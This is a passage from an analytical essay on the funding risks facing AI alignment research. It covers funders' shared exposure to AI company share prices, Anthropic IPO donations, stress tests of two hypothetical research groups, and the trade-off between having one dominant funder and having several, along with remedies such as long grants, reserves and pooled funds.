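Counting funders also assumes that they would leave at different times for different reasons. Funders have common exposure when their wealth or reputation rests on the same thing, so that they would lose the money or the will to give at the same time. Suppose a group has two funders, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping next year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If half of each funder's risk comes from a single event that would stop both, the chance is about 5 percent.

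For alignment research, a likely event of this kind is a fall in the value of AI companies, which would hurt the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and Moskovitz together. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, excerpts a New York Times story that put the expected value of Moskovitz's stake in the billions. Grouping the bulletin's funders by the source of their money gives a rough picture:

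| Source of the money | Funders | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors or endowment hold large stakes in AI developers | Coefficient Giving, OpenAI Foundation, SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact | 74 percent |
| Mixed or not public | Longview, Macroscopic, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | 21 percent |
| Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees | Astralis | 5 percent |

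If the funders in the first row all cut their giving together, they would in effect be one funder, and the field's effective number of funders would fall from 3.0 to 1.8.

That is a worst case, because these fortunes do not consist only of AI shares. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, most of Moskovitz's wealth comes from a stake of about 2 percent in Facebook's parent company, Meta, though Bloomberg dropped the stake from its estimate in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed it. Even if he still holds the stake, it offers only partial protection, because Meta is investing heavily in AI.

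Coefficient Giving has removed one smaller source of exposure. When it invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it gives the shares to a malaria charity by default, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to keep its policy grants free of a financial interest in the companies, but it does not cover Moskovitz's own shares.

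### The money that has not arrived

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will probably increase both the funding for alignment research and its exposure to interruption. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for charitable giving, all in Anthropic shares. The company put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock, and the company matches each pledged share with up to three shares. The seven founders have promised 80 percent of their holdings, but these promises are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the company's filing.

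The first two channels, including the match, were worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading, at roughly $95 a share. By the third day the price had fallen to $87.64, which lowered their value to about $144 billion. A further 70 percent fall would leave about $43 billion, still more than twenty times what the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026. However, the $43 billion would be a single pool of wealth for all causes, not a yearly budget.

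Even a crash might therefore leave alignment research better funded than it is today. The danger is greater for groups that expand before the money comes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until late that year. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will start making grants. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to grow so that they will be ready for the money.

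A fall in Anthropic's share price would threaten future grants but, unlike the collapse of FTX, not those already paid. Employees own their shares legitimately, so nobody could demand back the money they had donated before the fall. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* attributes this point to Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

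Grants also might not fall as fast as share prices. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away $1 billion a year. If those shares fell 70 percent, it would still have $13 billion and could keep giving at the same rate for more than a decade. Whether it did so would depend on the donors. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell's charities partly because Good Ventures had more money available. Donors who give more when their assets rise will probably give less when those assets fall.

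Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced global health commitments that average $1.75 billion a year. Alignment has no comparable public promise for those years. If Good Ventures lost much of its wealth and honored its existing commitments, more of the cut would fall on the rest of its giving, including alignment.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". AI companies' share prices can fall because interest rates rise or competition reduces profits, even while AI systems keep improving. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to how dangerous those systems are. On November 23, 2026, the Nasdaq index rose by about 6 percent because Nvidia's chief executive had got his job back, and Anthropic's shares fell. The link to valuations could still partly serve as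 a hedge, since alignment research would become less urgent if AI companies lost most of their value because progress had stalled.

### Four stress tests

Two hypothetical groups illustrate these risks. One is a small theory group that studies agent foundations, and the other is an interpretability laboratory that needs a lot of computing power.

| | Theory group | Interpretability laboratory |
|---|---|---|
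| Yearly cost | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| Money held | $600,000 | $9 million |
| Runway with no income | 6 months | 9 months |
| Funders | Large foundation 80 percent, many small donors 20 percent | Large foundation 40 percent, second foundation 25 percent, AI company 20 percent, government 15 percent |
| Effective number of funders | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Each group starts with a balanced budget. After a shock it keeps spending at the same rate and covers the lost income from the money it holds, and no new funder steps in. The tests make these assumptions:

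- **The main funder leaves.** Its payments stop immediately.
- **AI share values fall by 70 percent.** Both foundations and the company cut their payments by 70 percent. So do half of the small donors, who work in AI.
- **A company closes its alignment team.** It also stops paying the laboratory. Half of the theory group's small donations go to the dismissed researchers instead.
- **A political or reputational attack.** The theory group loses its foundation and half of its small donations. The laboratory loses everyone except its largest funder.

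| Test | Theory group: monthly loss | Money lasts | Laboratory: monthly loss | Money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder leaves | $80,000 | 7.5 months | $400,000 | 22.5 months |
| AI shares fall 70 percent | $63,000 | 9.5 months | $595,000 | 15 months |
| Company closes its team | $10,000 | 5 years | $200,000 | 3.75 years |
| Political or reputational attack | $90,000 | 6.7 months | $600,000 | 15 months |

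A share price crash would hurt the laboratory more than losing its main funder, even though no funder leaves in the crash, because three of its four funders depend on AI companies. Losing one foundation is a greater danger to the theory group than a crash.

The closure of a company's team looks mild in the table because the table counts only money. If the laboratory's experiments use the company's unreleased models, half of its projects might stop the same day, and no donation could restore access to the models. A fall in the company's shares might also lead it to close its team, and in that combined case the laboratory would lose $655,000 a month and run out of money in under 14 months.

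One commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could portray groups that take money from AI employees as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. METR, which evaluates AI systems, declines money from AI companies and their executives, partly to avoid this suspicion. Such a rule protects a group's reputation but leaves it fewer possible funders. If a group refused money from any fortune that depends on AI companies, only Astralis among the five largest funders would clearly qualify.

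These times are optimistic. Directors who keep three months of costs in reserve to close down properly would have less than four months, instead of seven and a half, to replace the theory group's foundation. Staff would also start looking for other jobs well before the money ran out, as they did in medical laboratories when grants came late.

The reserve may also be exposed to a fall in AI share prices. If the laboratory had received its $9 million as AI company shares and kept them, a 70 percent fall would leave it with $2.7 million, enough to cover the losses for four and a half months instead of fifteen. Groups can avoid this problem at little cost by selling donated shares as soon as they are allowed to.

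### Agent foundations and interpretability

The research agendas differ in cost and in how many funders want them. The table shows which funders have publicly invited or supported each kind of work, so it doesn't include private interest.

| | Agent foundations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Salaries | Salaries, computing and access to models |
| Commercial use | None yet | Some, in finding faults |
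| Funders with a stated interest | ILIAD, the Corrigibility Research Fund, some evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons | AI companies, Schmidt Sciences, AI Forge, Mercor |

ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, considers people outside universities but does not publish the size of its grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, a subject close to agent foundations. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, according to Manifund. A single one-year award from AI Forge is about $1.5 million, more than eleven times the total for that round.

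Yet agent foundations research is cheap. Ten theorists at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the bulletin's total for 2026. The agenda is exposed because few grantmakers can judge the work and fewer want to defend it. If each willing funder has a 30 percent chance of refusing a renewal, independently of the others, a group with two such funders has a 9 percent chance of losing both. With five funders, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.2 percent.

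Interpretability has more potential funders than agent foundations, but many of them depend on the same companies. It is therefore fairly safe from one grantmaker's change of mind and much less safe from a crash that hits those companies. Agent foundations is fairly safe from such a crash, but a single donor could end most of the independent work by losing interest. Another donor could rescue that work for about what CIFAR paid for its program on neural networks.

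### One dominant funder or several

Some people argue that the field would be safer with two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than with one twice as large, even though the total money would be the same. They point out that a group's survival can now depend on a single program officer's doubtful judgment. Groups therefore plan around what that funder is likely to approve, and they never propose some of their ideas. A scandal or loss of wealth at one dominant funder would also affect almost everyone in the field at once.

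Grant size also creates a practical problem, because a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant need different kinds of investigation, and a funder that is good at one may be slow or careless with the other. Coefficient Giving accepts at least part of this criticism. In a 2025 post that Transformer quotes, it said it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. Its influence also extends to the press, since Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

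There are good arguments against a second funder. It would need its own managers, and the two organizations may investigate the same proposals or accidentally pay for the same work twice. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and Coefficient Giving says staff time limits it more than anything else. A second funder would probably either hire from Coefficient Giving or make worse decisions for its first few years. If it hired the same people, much the same opinions would guide both budgets.

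The most serious objection is that more funders make it more likely that someone pays for a harmful project. A project needs only one backer, so the most optimistic funder decides. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that each funder has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project and a 20 percent chance of approving a valuable but unusual one. If they decide independently, the chances that at least one says yes are:

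| Number of funders | Harmful project gets money | Unusual good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 67 percent |
| 15 | 54 percent | 96 percent |

Having many independent funders helps unpopular research agendas survive, but it also helps bad ones survive. Which effect matters more depends on the research. A failed theory of agency wastes some salaries, so having many independent funders is clearly better for that kind of work. But a project that spreads dangerous methods, or provokes a political reaction against the whole field, can do harm that other funders cannot undo.

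Funders can reduce the risk by telling one another about serious concerns before they decide. This works best with a few large funders who still decide independently. A lone funder can also approve a harmful project, and has no peer to dissuade it. On balance, the case for several large funders is stronger than the case for one, at least for research whose worst outcome is wasted money. But a second large funder whose money came from Anthropic shares would give much less protection than one with money from elsewhere.

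Coefficient Giving is already trying to create more funders in global health. It is offering new funds $200,000 to more than $50 million each and plans to make at least thirteen grants (Budiman 2026, *Request for Proposals*). It will favor funds that could later attract $100 million or more from other donors. A similar program could help alignment research, though its funds would depend on Coefficient Giving until they attracted other donors.

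### What long commitments can do

The Ford Foundation has tested long commitments on a large scale through BUILD, which it began in 2015 to give social justice groups five-year grants they could spend as they liked. The foundation committed $1 billion at first and another $1 billion in 2021. The grants went to 574 organizations and ranged from around $2 million to more than $10 million.

Ford ended BUILD in 2025 as it changed presidents, even though independent evaluations had been very favorable. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025), the outgoing president, Darren Walker, wanted to let his successor shape what came next. He also thought the program had achieved its purpose by changing how Ford makes grants. Ford said it would pay everything it had promised and that grantees could apply for help with the transition,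 possibly including a new or final grant.

BUILD shows that a five-year funding commitment can survive a change of leadership, but that good results do not guarantee renewal. Recipients faced a known end date instead of a possible cancellation, which gave them time to prepare. Ford's staff began preparing the National Employment Law Project for the end of its funding as soon as it received its first grant, worth $12 million. The group found other large funders, and its assets grew from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024. Its president contrasts this with Benefits Data Trust, which received $25 million from two other donors between 2020 and 2022 and collapsed two years later. Two groups are too few to show how the other 573 recipients will fare.

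A long grant is most useful to an alignment group if the funder decides on renewal well before the grant ends. If the theory group's foundation gave a year's notice and kept paying, the group could continue for nineteen and a half months instead of seven and a half. With an exit grant of $480,000, half a year of the foundation's usual support, it could continue for thirteen and a half months. Either option costs a large funder very little, as long as most of its grantees don't leave at once.

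Other remedies have clearer limits:

- **Reserves.** A year's costs would protect the laboratory against any of the four shocks for at least twenty months. But the reserve would take $12 million, enough to run a second laboratory for a year.
- **Endowments.** Spending 4 percent a year, the theory group would need $30 million to support itself permanently. A fund that paid its costs for only ten years and earned 2 percent after inflation would need about $10.8 million. Both become hard to justify for a donor who expects the decisive years to come soon, and both make it harder to stop work that is going badly.
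- **Caps on one funder.** Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures limit their operating support for GiveWell to 20 percent of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). A popular charity can manage that. If Coefficient Giving applied the same cap to the whole alignment field while still giving $1 billion, the other funders would have to find $4 billion, almost five times what they expect to give.
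- **Pooled funds.** Astralis combines money from more than a dozen donors, with none dominant, so it could lose one without much damage. Matching can undo this protection. Tallinn's planned $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on $10 million from others, so one donor's withdrawal could have cost the pool another donor's money too.
- **Public money.** Taxes do not depend on a few companies' share prices, so government grants protect against a crash better than another technology fortune would. They bring political risk instead, and one-year awards cannot support a long research program.

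A mix of funding sources works best because each has a different weakness. The theory group could combine a three-year grant with a year's reserve and a second funder whose wealth is not in AI. This would cost a donor much less than an endowment and would address the two tests on which the group does worst. The laboratory needs all of this and also a way to keep working if one company withdraws access to its models. A grant can guarantee that only if another developer offers a suitable replacement.

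### Where the history misleads

Some of these dangers are smaller for alignment research than the old cases suggest. An accelerator must be finished before it produces any collisions, but a theory group that shrinks from ten people to five can still publish. If $100,000 of the group's $1.2 million budget goes to fixed costs, halving the budget would reduce the money for research by 55 percent, only slightly more than the cut itself. Alignment groups can also quickly approach another donor, while the fusion program depended on Congress alone. The comparison is closer for research that needs ever larger models and more computing, because its next step may cost far more than the last.

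In another respect, the history understates the harm of interrupting alignment research. A fusion program that loses five years can usually resume the same work later, but alignment researchers may need an answer before companies build a particular kind of system, and donors cannot make up the lost time afterwards. Coefficient Giving makes this argument for spending quickly now, and I think it is a good one.

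Fast spending has a later downside, however. Reid reports modeling that suggests global health funders do the most good when they smooth their spending over time. Coefficient Giving calls its increase in global health spending "a temporary surge" because it expects other donors to arrive. It says it will keep scaling up its AI funding as long as it finds projects worth backing, and it expects even larger growth across its causes in 2027 and 2028, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

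Hiring can also fall sharply when growth stops, even if nobody loses a grant, as young medical researchers found after the NIH budget leveled off. Training programs would be affected early. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year. If hiring in the field slowed after that, BlueDot would be training many more people at a time when far fewer jobs were open.
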